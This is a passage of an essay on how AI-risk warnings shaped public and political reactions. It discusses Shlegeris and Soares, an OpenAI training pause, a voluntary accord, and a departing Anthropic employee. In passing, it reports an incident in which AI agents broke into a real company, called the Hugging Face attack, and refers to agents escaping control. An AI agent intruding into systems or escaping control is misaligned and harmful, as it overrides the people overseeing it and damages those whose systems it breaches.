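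Shlegeris and Soares had already disagreed about this in 2025. Shlegeris thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares gave more credit to the people who had spent two years showing members of Congress what AI could do. Both may be partly right. Without the earlier warnings, many people might have taken the Hugging Face attack for an ordinary security failure, but there is no way to test this.

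The earlier warnings may also have affected who benefited from the attack. An advocate could point to her prediction if she had said publicly that AI agents might escape control, but not if she had privately expected this and talked only about terrorists. Being candid early is therefore a gamble that succeeds if the danger first appears on a small scale.

The calls were also weaker than Soares's demand. Amodei wanted to pace the development of superintelligence, while Soares wants to forbid it. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. So far, the stronger claim has become easier to believe, but governments and companies have accepted only modest demands. This is consistent with Kayser-Bril's view. But OpenAI lost time to its rivals when it paused training, so the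 pause is hard to explain as mere publicity.

The speakers mattered too. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic in September was much like the one in Soares's book a year earlier. But Coxon had worked inside a leading AI company and, according to NDTV, left before his shares vested. He also spoke two months after AI agents had broken into a real company.
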